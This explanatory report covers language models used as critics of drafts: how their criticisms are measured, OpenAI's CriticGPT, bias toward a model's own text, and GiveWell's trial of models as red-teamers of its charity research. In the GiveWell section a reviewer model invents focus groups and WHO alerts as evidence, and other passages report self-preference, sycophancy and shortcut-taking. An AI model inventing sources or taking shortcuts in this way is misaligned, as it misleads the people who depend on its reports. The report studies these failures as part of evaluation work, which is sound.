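# Using a second language model as a sceptical reviewer of drafts: what it catches and what it misses

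## How a model reviews a draft, and how its criticism is measured

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to text that people enter. People use these models to write and edit, and some also paste in a draft, ask for objections, and revise where an objection holds up. The drafts include charity research, policy memos, scientific papers, mathematical proofs and grant proposals. This report calls the model that criticises the draft the *reviewer model*, to distinguish it from the person or model that wrote the draft. The reviewer model produces a list of *criticisms*, each an objection to one aspect of the draft.

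Human experts also review drafts, but their time is scarce. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, estimates that reviewing one eleven-page paper on computer architecture takes about a day. A reviewer model takes minutes, but someone must then read its list of objections, some of which will be wrong.

### The practice, step by step

The writer first picks a reviewer model, ideally from a different developer than the model that helped with the draft, because models from the same developer (a *model family*) share much of their training and may miss the same problems.

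The reviewer model needs the draft and enough background to judge it. Staff at GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donations to them, first gave a model their published research on a programme and asked for critiques (*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2025). Many of the replies repeated concerns already in the research or raised academic points that did not affect the conclusion. Staff later had a model compile a 15–20 page overview of the academic literature, then gave the reviewer this overview along with the published report and internal papers such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts. Some set-ups also provide *tools*, which are programs the model can call while it reads. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues gave their reviewer models each scientific paper's supplementary files and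 source code, a command line and a web search. They blocked the publisher's sites, where a model could have found the published version or the human reviews.

Many writers also give the model a role with a *persona prompt*, which tells it to answer as, for example, a sceptical statistician or a local official. Wu's tool has 200 such reviewers, one for each combination of 10 subfields and 20 personas. By default, it selects the ten whose keywords best match the draft, without repeating a persona, and runs them separately so that they can't copy each other's comments.

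The prompt can also specify the form of the answer. GiveWell asked the model to list 20 to 30 candidate critiques, check whether each was already in the report, estimate its effect on cost-effectiveness, and select a final 15. Kim and colleagues capped the list at five items. Each had to start with a claim, followed by quotations from the paper, its code or outside sources, with a comment after every quotation. This format makes the list easier to check because quotations are quick to look up. Prompts also vary widely in length. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared a single sentence asking for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions.

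Finally, a person sorts the list. Wu's tool can help by grouping similar comments and ranking the groups by how many reviewers raised the point and how serious they rated it, but it cannot determine which objections are true. At GiveWell, gathering the material and running the prompts took about 15 minutes, and researchers then spent about an hour on the output. One critique, that free chlorine dispensers might weaken local officials' incentive to build piped water, seemed plausible to them, but it relied on focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that the model had apparently made up. The person sorting the list therefore has to judge each concern separately from the evidence given for it.

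### Kinds of weakness

Suppose a town official writes a four-page memo urging the council to replace its 12 diesel buses with electric ones. The memo has one flaw of each main kind.

| Kind of weakness | In the memo |
|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | All 12 buses are on the road by 2028 in the summary, but by 2030 in the timetable. |
| Wrong calculation or proof | Twelve buses at $400,000 each come to $4.8 million; the budget has $4.2 million. |
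| Citation that does not support the claim | For the claim that electric buses reduce asthma admissions, the official cites a study of roadside air that had no data on patients. |
| Faulty method | The maintenance saving comes from comparing another town's new electric buses with this town's 15-year-old diesel ones. |
| Omitted consideration or rival explanation | The budget has no line for chargers. |
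| Departure from the field's norms | Transport planners in the region cost a bus over its whole working life; the official stopped at five years. |
| Lack of novelty or importance | The transport department made the same proposal last year, and the memo adds nothing to it. |
| Unsuitability for the audience | Councillors need a figure and a recommendation; one page of the four is about battery chemistry. |

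A rival explanation the writer doesn't mention also counts as an omission. If the official had credited electric buses with lowering the other town's fuel bill, a good reviewer would have asked whether that town had also cut some routes.

Finding these flaws takes different kinds of knowledge. The contradiction and the bad sum are visible in the memo, and a short program could confirm the sum. A reviewer has to open the study to check the citation. Nothing in the memo shows that the chargers were left out, and every reviewer model can miss an omission of this sort. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of models and two commercial review services. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. One of the deleted passages was the statement that the researchers had reported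 all their measures and exclusions.

A reviewer has to know the field and the readers to judge norms, novelty and audience. Human and model reviewers appear to differ in how much attention they give these matters. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human and model reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The humans more often raised higher-order weaknesses, such as problems with a paper's framing or contribution, while the models gave more explicit arguments for their criticisms.

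A flaw's kind is also distinct from its *severity*, which is how much the flaw matters to the draft's conclusions. The clashing dates in the memo are quick to fix, but the maintenance comparison could invalidate the whole proposal.

### Precision, recall and false positives

Suppose the memo has only those 8 flaws, and a reviewer model returns 15 criticisms. Five of them each point to a different real flaw, and the other ten don't point to any.

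*Precision* is the share of the criticisms that are valid, here 5 out of 15, or 33%. *Recall* is the share of the real flaws that the reviewer found, here 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. The other ten criticisms are *false positives*, which object to flaws the draft does not have. For example, the reviewer might say that the memo gives no source for the price of a bus when there is one in a footnote. Kim and colleagues' experts often found a model making this mistake of reporting that something was missing when the paper contained it. Some researchers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.333 × 0.625 ÷ (0.333 + 0.625), or about 43%.

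Higher recall tends to come with lower precision. If the official asked for 40 criticisms, the model might find seven of the eight flaws, which would raise recall to 87.5% but lower precision to 17.5%. At GiveWell's pace of roughly four minutes per critique, sorting the list would take more than two and a half hours instead of one. Which list is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do.

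Real lists, unlike this one, contain duplicates and points that are true but petty, and researchers differ on which points count towards precision. In the benchmark that Kim and colleagues built, a criticism adds to precision only if it is correct, significant and backed by sufficient evidence. GiveWell's staff asked whether a critique was worth looking into. A reviewer with a precision of 30% under one standard may therefore be as good as one with 60% under another.

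A more basic problem with measuring recall is that nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real draft, so every study that reports recall has had to build a substitute for one.

### Five ways to measure criticism

The easiest substitute to obtain is what human reviewers wrote about the same draft. *Overlap* is the degree to which two reviewers raise the same criticisms, and it depends heavily on what counts as the same. If one reviewer objects that a chart lacks error bars and another that its colours are hard to tell apart, Kim and colleagues do not count a match, because the two criticisms are different even though they concern the same chart. Wu uses a more lenient standard, in which a *judge model* (a language model that scores reviews but does not write them) rates each pair of comments from 0 to 1. Any score of 0.35 or higher counts as a match, even if the comments only take a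 related angle.

Overlap with human reviews cannot show that a criticism is good. Wu's method measures hits, misses and false alarms against the human reviews, so it would count a real flaw that every human overlooked as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues add that a model's comments can match human comments fairly often and still emphasise different flaws. Human reviewers don't usually overlap much with each other. In Kim and colleagues' sample, only about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms appeared in another's review of the same paper.

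Asking experts to rate each criticism gets closer to what a writer wants to know. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who judged whether a criticism was correct and, if it was, whether it was significant and then whether the evidence for it was sufficient. Where two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance, a three-way choice, only 59.9% of the time. The method therefore gives firmer support to claims that a model's criticisms are correct than to claims that they are significant. It also takes a lot of expert time (469 hours for 2,960 criticisms) and does not measure flaws that no reviewer raised.

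A *planted error* solves that last problem, because the researchers know where they put it. The share of planted errors that a reviewer finds is its *detection rate*. Scoring reviewers by the errors they catch is older than language models. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) counted the major and minor errors that 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* detected, and tested whether training helped. Zubeldia and colleagues made four copies of each paper in their study. Three copies had four errors each, at levels from subtle to blatant, and the fourth had none added, so that the researchers could count false positives. A published preprint may already contain mistakes, though, so a complaint about an unaltered copy is not always a false positive.

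Tests with planted errors don't measure how well a reviewer would catch the mistakes that writers actually make. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the models caught nearly everything. After Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, the best system found 71 of the 100. The detection rate therefore depends on the person planting the errors as well as on the reviewer. Litvak also had no measure of false positives, because nobody checked the hundreds of other comments that the systems made. The method suits errors with a definite location, so Zubeldia and colleagues leave significance and novelty out of their test.

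In other studies, people say which of two whole reviews they prefer, or score each one. This is quick and takes in qualities such as tone that a count of criticisms ignores, but the ratings are easily biased. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS with repetition and filler, raising their average length from 268 words to 755. Evaluators who received the padded versions scored them about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Authors scored reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it. Both biases are a problem when judging language models, which can easily produce long reviews and have a known tendency to please the person they are answering (*sycophancy*).

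The last approach is to measure whether writers revise their text after receiving a model's feedback. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which the drafts were themselves peer reviews. Of the reviewers who received a model's feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, against 9.4% of the control group, who show how often reviewers revise anyway. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. A revision may not be an improvement, but independent researchers who did not know which version was which rated the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Given the results of Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, some of that difference in ratings could be due to the extra length. This kind of trial also misses any sound criticism that the writer ignored.

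### How far human reviewers agree

Several of these measures take human judgement as the standard, and NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent that judgement is. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

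Those are disagreement rates of 25.9% in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. Of the papers that one committee accepted, however, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. Committees choosing at random at the 2021 acceptance rate would have rejected about 77% of each other's choices, so the reviewers did better than chance. Some of the disagreement was over papers that a committee had marked as borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted those as agreements, the 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

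After correcting for harsh and lenient markers, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that a reviewer did not share with the others. They also followed the papers for seven years and found that scores correlated somewhat with later citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones.

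A model that disagrees with one human review may therefore be doing no worse than a second human would. Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both picked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. The same could happen with two reviewer models that learned the same habits.

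## OpenAI's model critics, and why the reviewer should be a different model

OpenAI improves its models partly by paying people to judge their answers. These judges miss flaws, especially in long or technical answers, so OpenAI's researchers began training models to point them out, on the theory that checking an objection is easier than coming up with one.

### Criticising summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested model critics on summaries of stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One story was about a king called Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned the game.

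OpenAI's paid workers wrote summaries, then criticisms of the model's summaries. They also judged, yes or no, whether a summary had a flaw and whether a criticism was valid and helpful. After each round, the researchers trained a model to imitate all the examples so far, so a single model learned both to write summaries and to criticise them.

To test whether the criticisms helped, the researchers asked workers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The workers with help listed about 50% more criticisms and took only slightly longer. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, while workers without help found fault with 54%. The largest increase was in minor criticisms, but workers with help also found more major flaws.

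To check whether workers were accepting bad criticisms because a model suggested them, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Workers with the model's help found the planted errors 45% of the time, and those without it 27%. The people who planted the errors judged 71% of the assisted workers' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted workers. The model was therefore a useful source of suggestions, even though people rated its criticisms as helpful much less often than human ones. The task was fairly easy and took people at most ten minutes, so the result may not carry over to harder documents.

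Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could describe every flaw it could detect. They had it write two summaries for the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first was to keep the summary that the model's yes-or-no judgement rated less likely to be flawed. The second was to have the model criticise both summaries, ask a person how severe each valid criticism was, and keep the summary with the milder one. The summaries chosen the first way were better, whereas the two methods should have done equally well if the model could describe everything it detected. The gap was about the same for small and large models.

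The researchers found a similar gap on logic puzzles but the reverse on addition and reading comprehension, so the gap depends on the task. Style may explain some of it, since a model could learn that certain workers write weaker summaries and mark those summaries down without finding a particular flaw. Because of the gap, a short, mild list of criticisms is weak evidence that a draft is sound.

### Planted and natural bugs in code

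In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to critique computer code. They tested it on two sets of bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. For the planted set, contractors added subtle bugs to the code and checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The natural set consisted of ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had already spotted in routine work, so it left out bugs that people tend to overlook. The natural bugs were more realistic than the planted ones, but less severe and easier to find.

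Most of the training used planted bugs. Contractors ranked several reviews of the same code, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. They then trained CriticGPT to write reviews that the reward model scored highly.

The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. On the natural bugs, contractors who did not know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's to the human one in 62.8% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know a particular code library. They note that better human reviewers surely exist.

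CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the criticism, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism lowered the rating substantially in only 6% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

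In another test, contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited reviews covered the serious problems much better than reviews by people alone, though no better than CriticGPT's unedited reviews. They contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than the unedited reviews, but more than the reviews by people alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing bad criticisms.

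In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem was correct, without running either. Comments from an early critic made no significant difference because the critic could not spot the bugs. The researchers had sampled many attempts from ChatGPT to get a correct solution to each problem, but they sampled only one criticism of each solution.

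### The trade-off between finding and inventing flaws

With CriticGPT too, longer reviews meant higher recall but lower precision. McAleese and colleagues' search method, *Force Sampling Beam Search*, lets the user choose how far to go in either direction:

1. The program makes CriticGPT begin by quoting a piece of the code, so that it has to comment on something. CriticGPT writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
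3. The program makes CriticGPT add another quotation and comment to each of the two, again in four versions, and keeps the best two of the resulting eight.
4. After four rounds there are 28 candidate reviews. The program picks the one with the highest total of the reward model's score plus a bonus for each quotation.

Suppose one candidate makes two criticisms and scores 3.0, while another makes five and scores 1.8 because some look doubtful. With a bonus of 0.2 per criticism, the totals are 3.4 and 2.8, so the shorter review wins. With a bonus of 0.5, they are 4.0 and 4.3, so the longer one wins. A larger bonus therefore favours longer reviews, which report more real bugs and more false ones. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, averaging two to five criticisms per review, and mostly used the one that averaged four. They did not know which was best for OpenAI's purposes. People editing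 CriticGPT's reviews achieved a better combination of coverage and accuracy than the models did at any setting.

OpenAI later chose to show its engineers fewer criticisms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer built into Codex, the company's coding system. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to make the criticisms for which this sum is largest:

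*chance the criticism is right × cost it would save − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a criticism takes four minutes to check, a real flaw would take an hour to deal with later, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. Checking saves time on average if the criticism has more than a 20% chance of being right. If the flaw would take only five minutes to deal with later, the chance has to be above 93%. By the same reasoning, a writer can ask for even doubtful objections to a draft's main argument but only near-certain ones about its wording.

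Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run code. Engineers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

The Codex reviewer uses the same underlying model as the Codex that writes code, and it did somewhat worse on its own work. In a test on known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Authors also acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues still consider it similarly effective on both. The difference may arise because Codex's bugs are harder to find, or because a model is a poor judge of its own work.

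### Do models favour their own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked each of three models to choose the better of two news summaries, one written by the model itself and the other by another model or a person. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the rates at which they preferred their own added up to more than 100%, which would not happen if both applied the same standard of quality.

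The models could also recognize their own summaries, GPT-4 with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, their preference for their own summaries grew in proportion. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the authorship labels. This suggests that a writer should not tell a reviewer model that it wrote the draft, although the experiments do not prove that recognition causes the preference.

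A model may also prefer its own text because the text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of the preference in capable models is justified. The harmful kind, where a model prefers its own worse answer, remains mainly on tasks the model does badly, and writing out a long chain of reasoning before judging reduces it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared how judge models vote on their own answers and on other models' answers. Only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. The bias is therefore narrower than it first appeared, but it is worst where a model makes mistakes, which is where an independent reviewer would be most useful.

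### Mistakes that different models share

A reviewer from another developer may still make the same mistake as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

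*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for accuracy when measuring how similar two models are, since two good models will often agree just because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91%, that is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account each model's confidence in every option.

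Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so the benefit of switching developers may shrink over time. However, both studies rely on questions with fixed answers, and two models have more room to differ when they write a review.

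### Self-review, a fresh session and another model

The simplest alternative to self-review is to show the draft to the same model as if someone else had written it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that models often corrected an error in outside text but left the same error in their own output. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so the models evidently could correct these errors.

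A fresh session, where the model sees the draft but not the conversation that produced it, might therefore help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 code samples, technical tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session had an average F1 score of 28.6%. This was significantly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than the 27.1% for a single review in the original session.

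The evidence for changing the model is stronger, at least on problems with a known answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems in mathematics, logic and other subjects, then mark their own and each other's solutions right or wrong. They measured how much accuracy rose when only the accepted solutions were counted. For example, if 60% of all solutions were correct and 75% of the accepted ones were, the gain would be 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of another model family. Models also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more like their own. The newest models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already did so while solving. Models in the Qwen3 family wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.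 Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

The results are less clear when the task is writing criticisms of a document. In a follow-up experiment, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used the same 30 pieces by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and added reviewers from other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, while Claude, given the same instructions in a fresh session, scored 28.6%. The difference was not statistically significant. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24.0% and 27.0%, no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

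Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors, though. Together, one review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Claude outscored every outside model on code but scored below all of them on the tutorials.

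About 9% of the outside reviewers' false positives also appeared to come from gaps in the reviewer's training, and most of those claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the draft did not exist. Song's figures are tentative because a program matched the criticisms to the planted errors by location and shared keywords. It may have missed some of Claude's correct criticisms, since the documents were in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

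The relative strength of the writer and reviewer may matter more than their model families. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 problems, then review their own and each other's programs without running them. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
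|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke five working ones. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's and broke 13, in some cases by discarding a sound solution and starting again. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, and GPT-5.5 had few real errors to find in Claude's work, so the experiment cannot show how two equally strong models would do.

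The set-up also made bad reviews more harmful than necessary. Xiang and colleagues told the reviewer to return a finished program, and nobody could reject its changes. A writer who asks for a list of criticisms can reject the bad ones, as OpenAI's contractors did when they deleted CriticGPT's comments.

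## GiveWell asks models to attack its charity research

GiveWell's staff had *red teamed* some of their charity research, which means deliberately looking for ways it could be wrong, but they did not have time to do this for every programme. From May to September 2025, they tried using language models to extend the effort. Charity research has no equivalent of running code to test a reported bug, as a programmer often can, so GiveWell relied on its own researchers to decide which of a model's criticisms deserved attention.

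### The trial

GiveWell tested the method on its research into six kinds of programme:

- chlorination of drinking water
- treatment of acute malnutrition in children
- screening and treatment for syphilis in pregnancy
- malaria vaccines
- seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives children antimalarial drugs in the months when the disease spreads most
- bed nets treated with insecticide

GiveWell estimates how much good a given amount of money does in each programme using a cost-effectiveness model, a spreadsheet that combines figures such as death rates, costs and the number of people reached. Staff mainly wanted criticisms that could change this estimate.

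Besides the repetition and academic quibbles described earlier, the replies to GiveWell's first prompt included problems with little evidence behind them and exaggerated how much some problems mattered. The prompt was probably too open. GiveWell's reports discuss many of their own weaknesses, so a model could fill a list by restating them, and GiveWell hadn't asked it to leave those out or to consider the effect on cost-effectiveness.

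For the later method, staff produced the literature summary with ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches for sources and writes a report on them. They told the reviewer model to use this summary and GiveWell's documents to understand the programme, then look for problems that these sources didn't discuss.

To encourage variety, GiveWell had the model list 20 to 30 possible criticisms before cutting them to 15. The prompt named six areas to consider: the quality of the evidence, the limits of the methods, other interpretations, obstacles to delivery, whether results would carry over to new places, and overlooked factors. The model had to explain why each criticism it kept was new and state how confident it was. GiveWell also included questions meant to draw out less obvious concerns, such as what someone from the target community would say about why the programme won't work.

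GiveWell staff tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT's criticisms the most consistently useful. They developed the prompt by trial and error and do not know which parts of it helped.

Researchers on each programme then reviewed the list. When a point looked credible, they asked the model for its sources or a fuller argument. Demanding many citations in the original prompt had produced worse criticisms, perhaps because the model had too many instructions to follow at once.

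### What the researchers kept

The table counts the criticisms that researchers thought worth looking into. It separates those new to GiveWell from those that staff had already thought of but not included in the material they gave the model.

| Programme | Criticisms produced | Worth looking into | New | Already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Malnutrition treatment | about 25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
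| Syphilis | about 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria chemoprevention | three separate lists | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

That makes 17 useful criticisms, six of them new. GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the criticisms were useful. The rest were unlikely to affect the conclusion or were based on a misunderstanding of the research, such as an objection to a data source that GiveWell does not use.

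The six reviews took about seven and a half hours of staff time, at 75 minutes per programme. That is 26 minutes for each useful criticism, or 75 minutes for each new one. These figures leave out the months spent developing the prompt and the time needed to investigate a criticism once someone has decided to keep it. Brendan Phillips, who answered questions about the trial for GiveWell, said staff had not rigorously compared the method with having researchers spend that time on the literature themselves.

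By December 2025, staff roughly estimated, without systematic retesting, that about 30% of criticisms were relevant, up from 15%, mainly because newer models invented less and understood GiveWell's work better. For a list of 15 criticisms that takes 75 minutes to review, that increase would cut the time per useful criticism from 33 minutes to 17. GiveWell did not consider the improvement large enough to change how its researchers work.

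The 11 criticisms that staff already knew about gave them no new ideas, but GiveWell took them as a sign that a model can find real problems. A reader objected that the model might have seen GiveWell's discussion of these problems in its training data. Phillips replied that they did not appear in GiveWell's public writings on those topics. The model could still have picked them up elsewhere. For example, one criticism was that chlorine can react with organic matter to form harmful by-products, which the World Health Organization discusses in its drinking-water guidelines. Raising such a point shows some knowledge of the field, though not much originality.

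The work on seasonal malaria chemoprevention came closest to a direct comparison with people. A human team was spending several weeks examining the programme's monitoring, delivery and costs, and the model raised some of the same problems without seeing the team's findings. One concerned the number of eligible children. If a programme treats 80,000 children in a district that officials believe has 100,000, it appears to reach 80% of them, but it reaches only 64% if the district has 125,000. GiveWell does not report how many of the team's findings the model missed, so we can't calculate the model's recall.

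### Three of the criticisms

The new criticism of the malnutrition research was about *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. GiveWell's estimate relied on children's weights before and after treatment. Suppose a child's weight varies between 7.8 and 8.2 kilograms from day to day, and a programme admits only children under 7.9 kilograms. The child can enter only on a day when they weigh less than usual, so they will probably weigh more later even without treatment.

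Staff agreed that this probably inflated their estimate of the weight gain, and began looking for another way to model the treatment. They also noted that the estimate left out other benefits of the programme, such as antibiotics and medical referrals, so they might not have overestimated the total benefit. The language model had found a faulty method in a central part of the analysis, which is the kind of criticism a writer would most want.

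For bed nets, the model suggested that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credited to the nets. Researchers found this plausible but thought better housing could make nets either more or less valuable. In a poor house, a net might cut bites per night from 12 to 3, while in a better house it might cut them from 3 to 0. Nobody at GiveWell knew which reduction would prevent more deaths.

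The suggestion's specific claim remained uncertain, but it was useful because it led staff to a broader concern. They rely on a review of 23 studies of nets, 18 of which took place before 2000. Since then, mosquito species and people's habits have changed, as well as housing. Electric light, for example, may keep people up later and expose them to more bites before they get under a net. GiveWell planned to check whether its general adjustment for differences from the original trials was still large enough.

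The model cited invented focus groups to support its objection that chlorine dispensers might delay piped water. When staff asked about them, the model could not substantiate the claim, and a quick literature search found nothing. Staff kept the objection anyway because GiveWell had already thought of it and they believed that delaying piped water by even two years could do significant harm. They planned to ask local officials and other experts whether dispensers have this effect.

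Similarly, in the syphilis review, the model warned that poor-quality or fake medicines could make treatment less effective. It cited World Health Organization alerts about penicillin, but staff could not find them. Researchers expected the effect to be modest, but decided they had spent too little time on the issue, given that GiveWell had directed almost $30 million to syphilis programmes.

Without the invented sources, both objections were only guesses, but GiveWell's researchers knew the subject well enough to see that they were worth checking. A writer new to the subject might have believed the focus groups, or dismissed the piped-water concern along with them. GiveWell counted the piped-water objection as useful, though Kim and colleagues' benchmark would reject it for lack of evidence.

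### Why syphilis went better than bed nets

GiveWell found the method more helpful where its staff had not fully reviewed the academic literature. The literature summary for syphilis included studies they had not seen. The language model's output also included the objection that few of the women's partners get treated, and an untreated partner can reinfect a woman. In one study in Kampala, Uganda, only 18.3% of partners received treatment. GiveWell's 2022 cost-effectiveness model assumed that 32% of treated women would be reinfected before their next birth, and staff now thought they might be underestimating the problem.

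Bed nets are among the programmes GiveWell has studied most, and the model rarely raised anything about them that staff had not considered. Malaria vaccines were difficult because they are fairly new and there is less research on them. According to Phillips, the method works best when there is plenty of published research that GiveWell has not yet read. The model can then find studies and point out where they differ from GiveWell's reports, which is closer to searching than to original thinking.

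The counts in the table only weakly support this explanation. Researchers kept three of about 15 criticisms for each of syphilis and bed nets, with two new ones for syphilis and one for bed nets. The stronger evidence is that the model found relevant syphilis studies that staff had missed, although GiveWell's own later review found others that the model had missed.

### Unreliable numbers

The model often attached a figure to a criticism, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without a sound basis. To calculate such a figure, a reviewer must work out which number in the spreadsheet the criticism would change, by how much, and how that would affect the rest of the calculation. GiveWell's most complex cost-effectiveness spreadsheets often have more than 1,500 lines across ten or more sheets. When Phillips tried to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to convert them into databases,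 it often took shortcuts or ran out of room for the material.

This also weakened the prompt's filtering step, where the model had to select criticisms partly by their effect on cost-effectiveness. A model that cannot estimate this effect cannot reliably put the most important criticisms first. GiveWell found that the model did not help filter its own results, so researchers had to filter them.

### What GiveWell's own staff had found

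GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes a much larger exercise, carried out by people from August to November 2023. About five researchers spent two weeks full-time on each of GiveWell's four top charities. Most had little experience of the programme they were reviewing, which gave them a fresh view. Five to seven other colleagues who knew the programmes better answered questions and assessed the team's arguments, and one to four outside experts commented on each charity.

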